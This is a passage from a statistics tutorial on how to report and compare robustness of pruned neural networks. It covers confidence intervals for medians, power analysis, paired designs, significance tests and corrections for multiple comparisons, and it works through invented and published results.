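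The worst run is also a noisy figure. If a ten-run study were repeated many times, its worst result would vary almost twice as much as its mean. A later run could also score lower than the worst one reported. If one run in ten collapses on average, about 35% of ten-run studies will contain no collapses, and their worst run will look healthy.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of runs that score above each possible level τ, which avoids having to choose one limit. For *n* runs with scores *x*:

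$$F(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i>\tau]$$

The curve starts at 100% and steps down as τ rises. It first drops at the worst run's accuracy and passes 50% at the median, and the area under it equals the mean. In the invented set, it falls to 90% at τ = 12.3 and stays there until τ = 41.2, so a reader who needs at least 40% robust accuracy can see that nine of the ten runs achieved it.

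### Medians with quartiles in pruning studies

Authors who plot a median often shade the area between the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Software packages calculate quartiles slightly differently. One common rule takes the medians of the lower five and upper five runs, which gives 43.0 and 45.7 for the invented set, and another gives 43.3 and 45.6. Under either rule, the shaded band does not show the 12.3. Even if two of ten runs collapsed, both quartiles would come from healthy runs.

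Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) use this kind of plot in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained small networks from 100 random initialisations to distinguish two classes of image, then removed the weights closest to zero without fine-tuning. Their plots show medians as lines and interquartile ranges as bands, although the caption also calls the curves "averaged". They use "robustness" to mean resistance to changes in the weights, not to adversarial examples, but the statistical problem is the same.

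The median suits one of their results particularly well. They also tested versions of the networks in which they replaced every remaining weight with its sign. On a hard task, such as telling sevens from nines, these networks performed close to chance at first, then improved abruptly once pruning had removed enough small weights. If each network makes this jump at a slightly different sparsity, the mean would show a gentle slope. The median still rises sharply because it jumps once half the networks have jumped. The drawback is that 25 of the 100 networks lie below the band at every sparsity, and a reader can't tell how far below.

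Box plots show more, because they usually mark outlying runs as separate points. For *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller* (2022), Zahn, Bustamante and colleagues trained and pruned 1,320 networks that control a simulated hawkmoth in flight, changing only the initial weights. Their box plot of the error at each sparsity shows the medians and many outliers.

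They also recorded how far they could prune each network before its error rose above a fixed limit, which is close to reporting a failure rate. The highest acceptable sparsity was 93% for 858 networks, or 65% of the total, and 95% for five. Several never met the limit at any sparsity. The abstract reports that on average a network can be pruned to about 7% of its weights. Depending on how many networks reached 94%, up to a third may have failed at the sparsity that the abstract presents as typical. The median network passed at that sparsity, so the median alone would not have revealed any of these failures.

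The boxes in *BreakingBED* look similar, but Vemparala and colleagues pooled results from two network sizes and every combination of attack strength and number of attack steps. For PGD, this gives 32 accuracies per compression method. How high a box sits therefore depends on which attack settings they included, and adding a few weak attacks would raise the median without any change to the networks. Elsewhere they average over five repeats, but only of the PGD attack.

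Other studies shade around a mean. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* plots averages over five seeds with a band of one standard error on each side. Such bands are easy to confuse with quartiles, and for the same normally distributed results they have very different widths:

| Shaded band | Typical distance from the centre, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One standard error, five runs | 0.45 |
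| Quartiles | 0.67 |
| One standard deviation | 1.00 |
| Lowest to highest of ten runs | 1.54 |

A method plotted with standard errors can look more than three times as consistent as one plotted with its full range, even if both vary equally from run to run. The gap widens with more runs because the standard error shrinks and the range grows, while the quartiles stay roughly the same.

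## How precise ten runs are, and how many to make

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a mean or median. Authors usually show the uncertainty with error bars or a shaded band, but these can represent several different quantities.

### What an error bar can show

The table shows six kinds of error bar for the invented data set with one collapsed run. Nine of the ten runs have robust accuracies between 41.2% and 46.5%, and the collapsed run has 12.3%.

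| Error bar | Invented data (%) | What it describes | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 12.3 to 46.5 | single runs | tends to widen |
| Quartiles | 43.0 to 45.7 | single runs | settles |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 31.0 to 51.7 | single runs | settles |
| Mean ± one standard error | 38.1 to 44.7 | the mean | shrinks |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 34.0 to 48.8 | the mean | shrinks |
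| 97.9% confidence interval for the median | 41.2 to 46.1 | the median | shrinks |

The range tends to widen as runs are added, because a new run can extend it but never narrow it. It can still be used to predict where the next run will fall. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the first ten, it has a 9/11 chance, or 82%, of falling inside their range. For the fifteen-round range in the preprint by Meng and colleagues, the chance is 14/16, or 88%.

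Readers often confuse the different kinds of error bar. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine adjusted a graph until two means looked only just significantly different. Many didn't adequately distinguish standard error bars from confidence intervals, although a 95% interval is 2.3 times as long as a standard error bar for ten runs and 4.3 times as long for three. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of undergraduates noticed that a graph didn't state which kind of bar it used.

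Another common mistake is to read the standard error as a measure of how much the results vary. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns against this. It adds that the range from one standard error below the mean to one above it is a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three values. In the invented data, this range contains only four of the ten runs and excludes their median, 44.8.

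### A confidence interval for the median

A confidence interval is a range that, over many repetitions of the study, covers the true value at a stated rate. For a median, calculating the interval requires only the probabilities of fair coin tosses, because each run is equally likely to land above or below the true median. Ten runs therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of above and below.

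The interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest run misses the true median only if at most one run lies below it or at most one lies above it. One pattern has no runs below the median and ten patterns have exactly one. The same count applies above it, which makes 22 patterns in all. The interval therefore covers the true median with probability 1 − 22/1024, or 97.9%. In general, for the interval from the *k*th-lowest to the *k*th-highest of *n* runs:

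$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{2}{2^{n}}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}$$

| Interval from ten runs | Coverage | Invented data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 99.8% | 12.3 to 46.5 |
| Second to ninth | 97.9% | 41.2 to 46.1 |
| Third to eighth | 89.1% | 43.0 to 45.7 |

No choice gives exactly 95%. With five runs, even the full range reaches only 93.8%, as Penn State's *19.1*, a page from an online statistics course, shows. Six is the smallest number of runs that allows a 95% interval. Penn State also advises choosing the interval before seeing the data, since an author could otherwise pick whichever of the second and third rows is more flattering.

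Under one common rule, the quartiles of ten runs are the third and eighth sorted values, so the range between them is also an 89% confidence interval for the median. This match is a coincidence of using ten runs. With a hundred runs, the quartiles stay at about the same values, while a 95% confidence interval for the median narrows to roughly the range from the 40th to the 61st sorted value.

The usual interval for the mean extends 2.26 standard errors on each side. This multiplier comes from the t distribution and allows for estimating the standard deviation from only ten runs. On the invented data, the interval is 34.0 to 48.8, which is three times as wide as the interval for the median, and its upper end is above the result of every run. The collapsed run inflates the standard deviation, which widens the interval equally in both directions. The interval for the median does not depend on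 how low the collapsed run fell.

A second collapse would change that. If two of ten runs score 0 and the rest are near 45, the median is still about 45, but the second-lowest score is now 0, so the 97.9% interval extends from 0 to about 45. Readers would miss this problem if only the median were reported.

Some claims need only a lower limit, such as Meng and colleagues' claim that their image networks keep at least half of their robustness at 70% pruning. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* (2001), the international standard for this method, has a table of such one-sided limits. For ten runs and 95% confidence, the limit is the second-lowest run. To support the claim about the median run at that confidence level, the networks in at least nine of the ten runs must keep at least half of their robustness.

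The method assumes that the runs are independent, but not that their results are normally distributed. If all ten runs pruned the same dense network, the interval applies only to that network.

### Why bootstrapping ten runs adds little

Many researchers calculate intervals with the bootstrap instead. They draw ten values at random from the ten results, with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. They take the median of each new sample, repeat this thousands of times, and report the middle 95% of the medians. On the invented data, this interval is 42.65 to 45.75.

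With ten runs and enough bootstrap repetitions, the lower limit always falls between the second- and third-lowest runs, and the upper limit between the eighth and ninth. The true coverage is therefore between 89.1% and 97.9%, depending on the distribution. The interval based on ranks is simpler and has known coverage. Real Statistics' *Bootstrapping for Order Statistics* uses 200 repetitions in a worked example with ten values, so each limit cuts off only about five resampled medians and may change when someone repeats the calculation.

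More bootstrap repetitions make the limits steadier but can't add information about the networks. If none of the ten runs collapsed, none of the bootstrap samples will contain a collapse.

Bootstrap intervals for a mean tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, note that the bootstrap understates the variance of a mean by a factor of (n − 1)/n. This makes the standard error about 5% too small for ten runs, which is tolerable, but 29% too small for two. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) repeatedly split runs of a single algorithm into two groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive in about 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%. They advise against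 bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs.

### Error from the test images

All the intervals above describe variation between runs. The test images are also a sample, and for one network with a true robust accuracy of p, tested on m random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

| Test images | Standard error at p = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 256 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
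| 10,000 | 0.5 |

If the 256 images in a test happen to be easier than most, every network will score too high. Averaging the scores of a thousand networks will give a very precise estimate of robust accuracy on those images, but the estimate will still be too high for images in general.

Extra seeds do remove a small part of this error, since networks don't all fail on the same images. If ρ is the average correlation between two networks in which images they get right, the error that remains after averaging over unlimited seeds is

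$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Knopov and Shvai measured this correlation for clean accuracy. It was 0.57 for a thousand small CIFAR-10 networks and 0.70 for the 25 MultiBERTs models on SST-2, where models judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. The SST-2 models averaged 92% on 872 sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points between models. The standard error from the choice of seeds is therefore 0.10 points. The formula gives a standard error of 0.77 points from the choice of sentences, which more seeds would not reduce.

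How much this error matters depends on the claim. When two methods are tested on the same images, much of the error cancels in the difference between their results, so adding it to the variance between runs would make the study needlessly large. On SST-2, Knopov and Shvai calculate that doing so would raise the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. But the error counts in full when an author compares a result on 256 images with a published figure for other images, or makes a claim about images in general.

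### The number of runs needed to detect a difference

To choose the number of runs, an experimenter needs the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that a true difference of δ has an 80% chance of producing a significant result at the 5% level. For two methods with the same σ, the number of runs per method is approximately

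$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Setting n to ten gives δ ≈ 1.25σ, so ten runs per method can reliably detect only differences larger than the standard deviation. A t-test needs a slightly larger difference, about 1.3σ, because it estimates σ from the same runs.

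The next table uses standard deviations from robustness experiments described above.

| Source of σ | σ (points) | Runs to detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training, median of 21 methods, AutoAttack | 0.22 | under 5 | under 5 | under 5 |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, least stable case | 0.83 | 44 | 11 | under 5 |
| Pruned, adversarially trained MNIST networks, PGD | 1.3 | 107 | 27 | 7 |
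| LeNet-5 with ordinary training, FGSM | 1.9 | 227 | 57 | 15 |

So ten runs may be more than enough for one experiment and far too few for another. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to a standard deviation of 5 points and gets 16 runs per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. If the results are roughly normal, comparing medians instead of means takes even more runs. For the 1-point difference in the last row, the number rises from 57 to about 89.

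Studies of clean accuracy need far fewer runs. Lin, Ran and colleagues (2021), in *EZCrop*, repeated their pruning experiments 20 times on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, and the standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.17 points. On one network, their method beat its closest rival by 0.23 points. The formula gives six runs per method for that gap. If σ were 1.9 points, as for LeNet-5 under attack, the same gap would require more than a thousand runs per method.

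Pruning papers often claim that a method preserves robustness, but a non-significant difference doesn't show this. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs needed to show that two methods differ by less than a chosen margin δ. At 80% power, it gives about 17.1σ²/δ² runs per method, or 62 runs when δ is 1 point and σ is 1.9. This assumes that the two methods are exactly equal, and any real difference raises the number. They worked out the formula after an earlier study by Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each. That study had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence and would have needed about twelve runs per method.

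### When σ comes from a pilot study

The experimenter rarely knows σ in advance, and a small pilot study estimates it badly. A standard deviation of 1.9 points from ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.5 points, assuming the results are normally distributed. The number of runs needed, listed as 57 in the table, could therefore be anywhere from 27 to 189.

Pilots usually lead to studies that are too small. Knopov and Shvai tested this on the thousand CIFAR-10 networks, which differed only in their seeds. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, put its standard deviation into their formula, and drew the number of new runs the formula gave. About two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and the studies had 60% to 66% power instead of the intended 80%.

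One cause is that a variance estimated from a few runs falls below its true value more often than above it. The other is that bad seeds are rare. Most of the networks had similar accuracy, but the worst tenth were at least 2 points below the median, and the worst network was 8 points below. A pilot of ten runs in total has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

Replacing the pilot's variance with a cautious upper estimate raised the power to 78% to 80% but required about 50% more runs. For two pilots of five runs each, this means multiplying the pooled standard deviation by about 1.32 before using the formula. Knopov and Shvai also recommend leaving the pilot runs out of the final test.

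Colas and colleagues prefer a larger pilot, of at least 20 runs, and more runs in the main study than the formula suggests. That is feasible for a data-free method that prunes a network in minutes, but it takes a lot of compute if every run includes adversarial training. In that case, the cautious upper estimate is more practical.

The experimenter should estimate σ from the pilot, but set δ to the smallest loss of robustness that would change a decision. The difference observed in a few pilot runs may be much larger than the true one, and a study designed around it would then have too few runs to detect the true difference.

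Researchers should also fix the number of runs before starting, because testing after every new run and stopping at the first significant result produces many more false alarms than the stated 5%. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, used a plan file written before any run. The file listed three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more, so the researchers could neither stop early nor choose favourable seeds.

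### Failures that ten runs can miss

If a method's true collapse rate is q, ten independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 5% when q is 26%. Ten runs without a collapse are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate of 25%. The same calculation gives Pan's bound of 53% after four successes.

Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a collapse, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs. One collapse in ten runs, as in the invented data, is hardly more informative, since the 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate is 0.3% to 44.5%.

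The table gives the precision for other numbers of runs. The third column is the distance from the mean to either end of its 95% confidence interval.

| Runs per method | Interval for the median (at least 95%) | Margin of error for the mean | Detectable difference between means | Highest collapse rate consistent with no collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 1.24σ | 1.77σ | 45% |
| 10 | 2nd to 9th | 0.72σ | 1.25σ | 26% |
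| 20 | 6th to 15th | 0.47σ | 0.89σ | 14% |
| 50 | 18th to 33rd | 0.28σ | 0.56σ | 6% |

Going from five runs to ten improves precision a great deal, partly because five runs give such a poor estimate of σ. But even 50 runs give little information about failures that happen once in a hundred prunings.

### Published advice

No published guidance supports ten runs as a general rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make such a split, so one example doesn't show how often the groups would differ significantly. The paper suggests using power analysis to choose the number of runs and doesn't recommend a specific number.

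Colas and colleagues followed that suggestion and arrived at ten runs in one example, which compared two versions of a learning algorithm on a simulated running robot. They calculated that the chance of missing a difference as large as the one in their pilot was 51% with five runs of each version and 19% with ten. The full experiment, with ten, found a significant difference. But the difference was larger than the standard deviation of either version, and the calculation assumed a one-sided test. A two-sided test would need at least twelve runs.

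*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds and then calculating the sample size needed. It notes that ten runs are enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. This is probably the best short advice for pruning studies too.

### Getting more from the same compute

The biggest saving often comes from pairing. If both methods prune the same dense networks, the experimenter can analyse the difference within each pair, and whatever makes one dense network unusually robust largely cancels. With a correlation of r between paired results, the required number falls to

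$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If σ is 1.9 points and r is 0.8, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 12 dense networks with pairing, instead of 57 per method without it. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a protocol based on paired differences for researchers who can make only about three runs. Pairing helps, but with three runs the 95% interval still extends 2.5 standard deviations of the differences on each side of their mean.

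Using the same seed number for both methods may not be enough to make their results correlate positively. Knopov and Shvai matched networks by seed in two comparisons, one of them between two training algorithms. The correlations were −0.23 and −0.44, so pairing would have slightly increased the number of runs needed. With ten pairs, these correlations could be due to chance, but a shared seed doesn't guarantee similar results. Using the same dense network for both methods links their results much more strongly, because the two pruned networks start from the same trained weights.

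Strong attacks are slow, and one AutoAttack evaluation in the *RobustBench* study took almost twelve hours. Attacking 10,000 images on one network takes about as long as attacking 1,000 images on each of ten. If the run-to-run standard deviation σ is 1.9 points and robust accuracy is near 50%, the single network gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for accuracy on images in general, and the ten networks give at most 1.7. If σ is only 0.2 points, the single network gives 0.5 points and the ten networks give up to 1.6. When two methods are compared on the same images, most of the image error cancels, which strengthens the case for using more networks.

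## Judging whether one pruning method is more robust than another

Two pruning methods almost never have exactly the same average robust accuracy. An experimenter who finds a difference needs to know how large it is and how much of it could be chance. The best design is usually a paired comparison, in which both methods prune the same dense networks:

1. Train several dense networks from different seeds and save their weights.
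2. Prune each of them with both methods, to the same sparsity and with the same fine-tuning.
3. Attack all the pruned networks with the same attack, budget and test inputs.
4. For each dense network, subtract one method's robust accuracy from the other's.
5. Report the average difference with a confidence interval.

Here are invented results for ten dense networks, in % robust accuracy:

| Dense network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
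|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 46.1 | 43.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 41.9 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Method B | 45.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 46.8 | 41.4 | 44.2 |
| A minus B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The ten differences give a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.3 points, so method A is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. If the experimenter treated the paired results as two unrelated groups, the interval would be −1.2 to 2.8 points and the comparison would be inconclusive.

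### Why pairing helps

As noted above, subtracting paired results largely cancels whatever the dense network contributes to both. If r is the correlation between the paired results, the variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

In the example, the standard deviations are 2.0 points for method A and 2.2 for method B, and the correlation r between their results is 0.94. The standard deviation of the differences is only 0.76 points, but it would be 3.0 if the results were uncorrelated. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing, but for unpaired results their appendix adds the two standard deviations, which would give 4.2 points here. It should add the variances and take the square root, which gives 3.0.

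If the results turn out to be uncorrelated, pairing makes the confidence interval about 8% wider, because a t-test on ten differences has half as many degrees of freedom as one on two groups of ten.

There is good reason to expect a positive correlation between the two methods' robust accuracies when both prune the same network. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) compared pruned networks with their dense parent network and with a separately trained dense network, looking at which pixels drove each network's decisions and how each reacted to random noise. The pruned networks behaved more like their parent than the separately trained network did. These tests didn't use adversarial attacks, so the correlation in robust accuracy may be weaker or stronger.

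Using different dense networks can also change the result of a comparison. In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture but different learning rates, then pruned each in two ways. Global pruning removed the smallest weights in the whole network, and layerwise pruning removed the smallest in each layer. The methods were about equally accurate on one network, but global pruning was more accurate on the other at high compression.

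Blalock and colleagues found that reporting the change from the dense network's accuracy, as many authors do, isn't enough to correct for different starting points. In their example with two networks, layerwise pruning of one appeared to beat global pruning of the other when measured by change in accuracy, although layerwise pruning never won when both methods pruned the same network. Their example is also a reason to use several dense networks, because the gap between two methods can depend on the network.

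A fair comparison also requires both methods to be fine-tuned in the same way. Blalock and colleagues compared published results for one ImageNet network, including several versions of the same basic method, which removes the smallest weights. These versions differed in implementation, pruning schedule and fine-tuning, and their accuracies varied nearly as much as those of different pruning methods. If an author fine-tunes a new method carefully but copies a rival's result from an older paper, the difference between the two results may therefore come from the fine-tuning.

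### Attacking the same inputs

Pairing also works for individual images. Suppose two networks are attacked on the same 1,000 images. Both classify 390 correctly, only network A is right on another 60, and only network B is right on another 40. Network A's accuracy is therefore 2 points higher. Images that both networks get right or both get wrong don't contribute to this difference, so its standard error depends mainly on the other 100 images and is 1.0 point. If the networks had been tested on different images, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

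Evaluators of language models also use pairing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain from it "free", because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others too. In the paper's worked example, pairing reduces the variance by a third. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models with about 50% accuracy on a test of 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points to be significantly different without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

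Pairing images doesn't replace the ten dense networks, which a claim about the methods still needs.

A null comparison can check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one between two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise. In a pruning study, the experimenter can prune the dense networks twice with the same method but different seeds, then analyse the results as though they came from two methods. At a 5% significance level, only about 5% of such comparisons should show a significant difference. The check requires that the pruning method or fine-tuning step involve some randomness.

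### Four significance tests

A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally robust. The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of the n differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation. In the example, t is 0.80/0.24, or 3.3.

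The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. In the example, the two negative differences are the smallest and third smallest. The sign test ignores size and counts how often each method won, here 8 to 2.

Welch's test is for unpaired groups, such as when each method trains its own networks. It compares the two means and allows the groups to have different spreads:

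$$t=\frac{\bar A-\bar B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}$$

| Test | What it assumes, besides independent runs or pairs | p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | differences roughly normal | 0.009 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | differences symmetric about their centre | 0.014 |
| Sign test | nothing about the shape of the distribution | 0.11 |
| Welch's test | two unrelated groups, each roughly normal | 0.40 |

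Welch's test is wrong for these data because the groups are paired. The table includes it to show how much information is lost by ignoring the pairing.

A collapsed run affects the two tests differently. Suppose method B's seventh network collapses to 5% instead of reaching 46.7%. The mean difference rises from 0.8 to 5.0 points in favour of A, but the paired t-test is no longer significant (p = 0.26) because the standard deviation of the differences grows by a larger factor. The Wilcoxon p-value stays at 0.014, since the seventh difference was already positive and now has the highest rank. The experimenter should report the collapse separately, because readers can't tell from either p-value that one network in ten failed.

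With n pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for the Wilcoxon and sign tests is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs. A study with five seeds therefore can't reach the 5% level with either test, even if one method is more robust with every seed. Researchers should choose the test before they see the results, because running all four and reporting the lowest p-value would produce more false positives.

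### Medians and the chance of winning

As with clean and robust accuracy, the difference between two methods' medians need not equal the median of their differences. In the ten-network example the first is 0.45 points and the second 0.9, and the two can even have opposite signs:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Method B | 41 | 51 | 45 | 45 |
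| B minus A | 1 | 1 | −15 | 1 |

Method B has the lower median, but it does better on two of the three networks. The median difference is more relevant to someone choosing a pruning method for one dense network. Neither figure shows the 15-point loss.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing methods by the probability that A beats B in a single run. They estimate it as the share of pairs in which A does better:

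$$P(A>B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A_i>B_i]$$

They then calculate a bootstrap interval for this probability. They call A better only if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above a chosen threshold, for which they suggest 0.75. In the example, A wins 80% of the time, but the interval extends from 0.5 to 1, so the comparison is inconclusive by this rule, although the paired t-test found a clear difference. Counting wins, like the sign test, ignores the sizes of the differences.

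Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that it takes 29 runs to reliably detect a true probability of 0.75 that one method beats the other. Their formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one method with every run of the other. A test that counts wins only within pairs of runs would need roughly 40 pairs.

They also simulated how often different rules lead to errors. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the differences that met their standard and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. Comparing averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold, chosen to match typical published improvements, missed about 90%. Using the probability of winning missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time. Averages can still be compared with a t-test, which the paper explains does better than the fixed threshold because its own threshold depends on the spread and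 the number of runs.

### A real difference of half a percent

Guo and colleagues' ten linear classifiers, which distinguish ones from sevens, are a good published example for these calculations. After the team removed a third of each classifier's weights, the average change DeepFool needed fell from 2.0103 ± 0.0022 to 2.0009 ± 0.0016.

If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is

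$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0022^2+0.0016^2}{10}}=0.00086$$

The difference of 0.0094 gives a Welch's t of about 11. Significance at the 5% level requires 2.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Welch's test treats the two groups as independent, but each pruned classifier came from one of the dense ones. A paired test needs the ten individual differences, which the paper doesn't list, but the reported standard deviations give a lower limit on t. The standard deviation of the differences can't exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, 0.0038, so the paired t must be at least 7.8. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, Welch's t is still about 3.5.

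The effect is real but tiny. The attacker needs a change about 0.5% smaller than before, which would hardly matter to anyone who uses the classifier. It would still count as meaningful by the standard of Bouthillier and colleagues, because a randomly chosen dense classifier would beat a randomly chosen pruned one more than 99.9% of the time if the results are normally distributed. Their measure compares a difference with the noise, and these classifiers have almost no noise, so the experimenter still has to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

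For deep networks, whether a difference in robustness is significant can depend on what ± means. Guo and colleagues also trained LeNet-5 with a penalty that makes more of its units inactive, which raised accuracy under FGSM from 73.9 ± 1.9% to 77.3 ± 0.8%. Assuming ten networks in each group, the difference is significant if the ± figures are standard deviations (Welch's t = 5.3) but not if they are standard errors (t = 1.7).

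### Sweet spots and single images

Merkle and colleagues tested far more combinations than Guo's team. They applied nine pruning methods to four architectures at seven compression rates, including no compression, and tested every network against three attacks, each at four budgets. They report every result as an average over five seeds, without any measure of spread.

The paper discusses one architecture in detail, ResNet18, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and attacked on 256 images. It identifies "sweet spots", levels of mild pruning that seem to preserve or improve robustness. Its example is a method that removes the smallest weights across the whole network. The table shows some of the robust accuracies for that method, in %:

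| Attack budget | Unpruned | 1/2 of weights left | 1/4 left | 1/16 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.125/255 | 74.61 | 75.00 | 75.23 | 72.19 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 34.77 | 37.73 | 34.69 | 15.78 |
| L2, 15 | 47.73 | 46.41 | 48.20 | 39.06 |
| L0, 170 | 27.66 | 31.02 | 26.44 | 10.23 |

The gain from 74.61 to 75.00 is 0.39 points, which means that each network classified on average one more of its 256 test images correctly after pruning. Across all five seeds, the number of correct classifications rose from 955 to 960 out of 1,280. The largest gain, from 27.66 to 31.02, is between eight and nine images per network.

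The nine clean accuracies before pruning differ only by chance, so they give a rough idea of how much of this is noise. Their standard deviation is 0.53 points. Each is an average over five seeds, so single runs must have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Robust accuracy may well vary more. Each method started from its own dense networks, so comparisons between methods are unpaired, and two methods could easily differ by a point in clean accuracy before pruning.

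Comparisons between a method's pruned and unpruned networks are paired, because each pruned network comes from one of the dense networks. Readers need the individual results to calculate a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points in robust accuracy and the correlation between dense and pruned versions is 0.5. The average gain over five seeds would then have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. A gain of 0.39 points would be well within that margin, while a gain of 3.4 would just be significant.

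Nine of the twelve attack settings show a gain when half the weights remain, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent gains would be. All twelve settings use the same five dense networks, and the four budgets of each attack measure nearly the same thing. If those five networks happened to improve with pruning, most of the settings would show a gain.

The larger effects are much more convincing. With a sixteenth of the weights left, robust accuracy falls by 19 points at the largest L∞ budget and by up to 23 points under the L0 attack. Removing half the weights this way probably doesn't seriously harm this architecture, since the largest drop was 1.3 points, but the results don't establish that mild pruning makes networks more robust.

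### Choosing the best of many results

Merkle and colleagues also report that for every attack, at least one pruning approach keeps robust accuracy stable or raises it at moderate compression. This would probably be true even if pruning had no effect. Each method would then have an even chance of showing a gain, so the chance that at least one of nine independent methods shows one would be 511/512, or 99.8%.

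The best of many results also tends to look better than it is. The next table assumes that no method has any effect and that the results are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard error of 0.9 points, as in the calculation above. Nine methods at six pruning levels give 54 results for each attack setting.

| Results compared | Average gain of the best one | Chance of at least one false positive at 5% |
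|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 9 | 1.3 points | 37% |
| 18 | 1.6 points | 60% |
| 54 | 2.1 points | 94% |

The true inflation would be somewhat smaller in a study like this one, because a method's results at neighbouring compression rates come from the same networks and are therefore correlated. Averaging over more seeds would also reduce it.

The best remedy is to repeat the winning comparison with new dense networks and, if possible, new test images. The experimenter reports only the new result, as with a lucky seed. The repeat takes little compute compared with the original search, since it covers one method at one sparsity instead of 54 combinations.

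### Correcting for many comparisons

When repeating the experiment isn't feasible, a correction can limit false positives. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 54 comparisons, a p-value has to be below about 0.0009 to count as significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values from the m comparisons and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. It finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05k/m and counts the k smallest p-values as significant.

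Suppose that an author compares a new pruning method with five rivals and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.21:

| Correction | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3 |
| Holm | 2 |
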